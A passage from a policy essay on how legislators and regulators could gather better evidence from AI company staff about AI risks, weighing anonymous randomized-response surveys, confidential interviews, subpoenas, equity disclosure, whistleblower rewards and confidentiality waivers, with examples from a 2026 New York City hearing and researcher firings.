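Access helps less with forecasts. A researcher who has used an unreleased model may have a better idea than a professor of what AI will be able to do in six months, but she has no comparable advantage in predicting whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, because nobody has observed the outcome. Forecasts also spread easily among colleagues, so treating ten colleagues' forecasts as independent is especially misleading.

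Officials could ask staff for predictions they can check. An employee might give the probabilities that her company's best model will complete a certain research task without help by June and that outside testers will find a way around its safeguards. After a few rounds, officials would know whose forecasts deserve attention. A good record on short-term questions would not prove that someone was right about extinction, but it would be better evidence than a job title.

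Employees' inside access helps them least in choosing between policies. Kelly and Sanders cited much the same fears, yet Kelly wanted examiners inside the companies and Sanders wanted development to stop. Employees' knowledge of the models could not settle which was better, because that depends on matters such as what would be lost in a pause and whether other countries would join it.

An employee's preference may still be based on useful knowledge. A tester who wants a longer minimum testing period may know from experience how long it takes to investigate a strange result. Legislators can rely on her for that and ask economists what the delay would cost, lawyers how to define a test, and voters whether the extra testing is worth the cost.

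### Ways to get better evidence

Governments had tried some of the possible remedies at AI companies by late 2026, but not all of them:

| Remedy | Main cost | Known government use at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent anonymous survey | Companies must supply staff lists | None |
| Confidential interviews | The public can't check what staff said | Channels for confidential reports in New York and the EU |
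| Testimony under subpoena or oath | Witnesses become cautious | New York City subpoenas and FTC demands |
| Disclosure of equity | Loss of privacy | None |
| Confidentiality waivers | Leaks of trade secrets or dangerous details | None |

An independent survey would be the best way to find out how common a concern is among a company's staff. An outside body would draw a random sample from the full staff list and report results only for groups large enough to keep individuals anonymous. If many people declined to answer, the range of possible support would still be wide. The US government has surveyed its own workforce for years through the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, so the method is not new. But AI companies have little reason to volunteer, so a legislature would probably have to require the survey.

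The survey could protect employees even from the people running it. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" is the employee's real answer. About half of the sample will say "yes" because of the coin. If 60 percent say "yes" in total, the other 10 percent come from the half who told the truth, so the true figure is about 20 percent. This estimate would be less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 replies, its margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5.

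Questions to staff should mostly be about events. A regulator would learn more from "Did you see a release go ahead this year before testers had finished?" than from "Are you worried about safety?"

Confidential interviews can produce details that a survey can't. Before New York City's October 2026 hearing on AI risks, Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA since the 1970s, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them.

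Both of these depend on volunteers. A regulator that chose 40 testers at random and interviewed all of them would avoid much of the self-selection, and managers would find it harder to guess who had complained. The regulator would need interviewers who understand the technical work, and legislators would have to trust its summary. If only three people knew about a flaw, the company could still guess who had described it.

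Subpoenas can get reluctant companies to attend hearings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the New York hearing after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But the companies chose whom to send. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. The council would have learned more about testing at OpenAI, Google and Meta if it had asked for the people who do it.

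Each speaker at the hearing also had little time. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers in just over ten hours, an average of less than six minutes each. A committee that wants to establish one disputed fact would do better to question three people for an hour each, with the relevant documents in front of them.

The easiest remedy is for witnesses to disclose their equity. A witness could state a range, such as $1 million to $5 million, and name the companies. The US House already requires outside witnesses to disclose certain government grants and foreign funding, and the Food and Drug Administration encourages public speakers at its advisory meetings to mention financial ties to the companies concerned. Some employees would rather not testify than reveal their wealth, so a committee might let them disclose it privately. Legislators would also have to remember that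 equity can sway a witness either way, and ask about new jobs and advocacy funding.

Policymakers should also ask about rewards. One of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers from AI companies. This would give them a financial reason to allege violations, but weak complaints would rarely pay, because the city would first have to recover a fine. Suppose the reward raised the share of people who speak from 5 to 20 percent among those with a justified concern, and from 2.5 to 10 percent among those without. People with a justified concern would still be twice as likely to speak as those without, and there would be four times as many statements.

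A confidentiality waiver would do the most to get facts to officials. A company would promise not to enforce its confidentiality agreements against employees who answer questions from a named inquiry. The inquiry could hear trade secrets and weapons-related details in closed session, though every extra person who hears them makes a leak more likely. A company that refused even a narrow waiver would raise the suspicion that Milgrom described, though less so if the questions involved real trade secrets.

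A waiver would need to cover firing as well as lawsuits. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026 after finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The company says in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, which the deleted messages might have confirmed or disproved. They also say the firings will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

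Whoever was right, other employees who can't tell which conversations are grounds for dismissal will probably have fewer of them. Casar and his colleagues asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The promise would be most useful if it also named the people and agencies staff may talk to.

Governments could also rely less on staff by making companies disclose more. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes another measure, under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC would still need a way to learn that a company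 had left something out, and the company's employees would be the most likely to notice.
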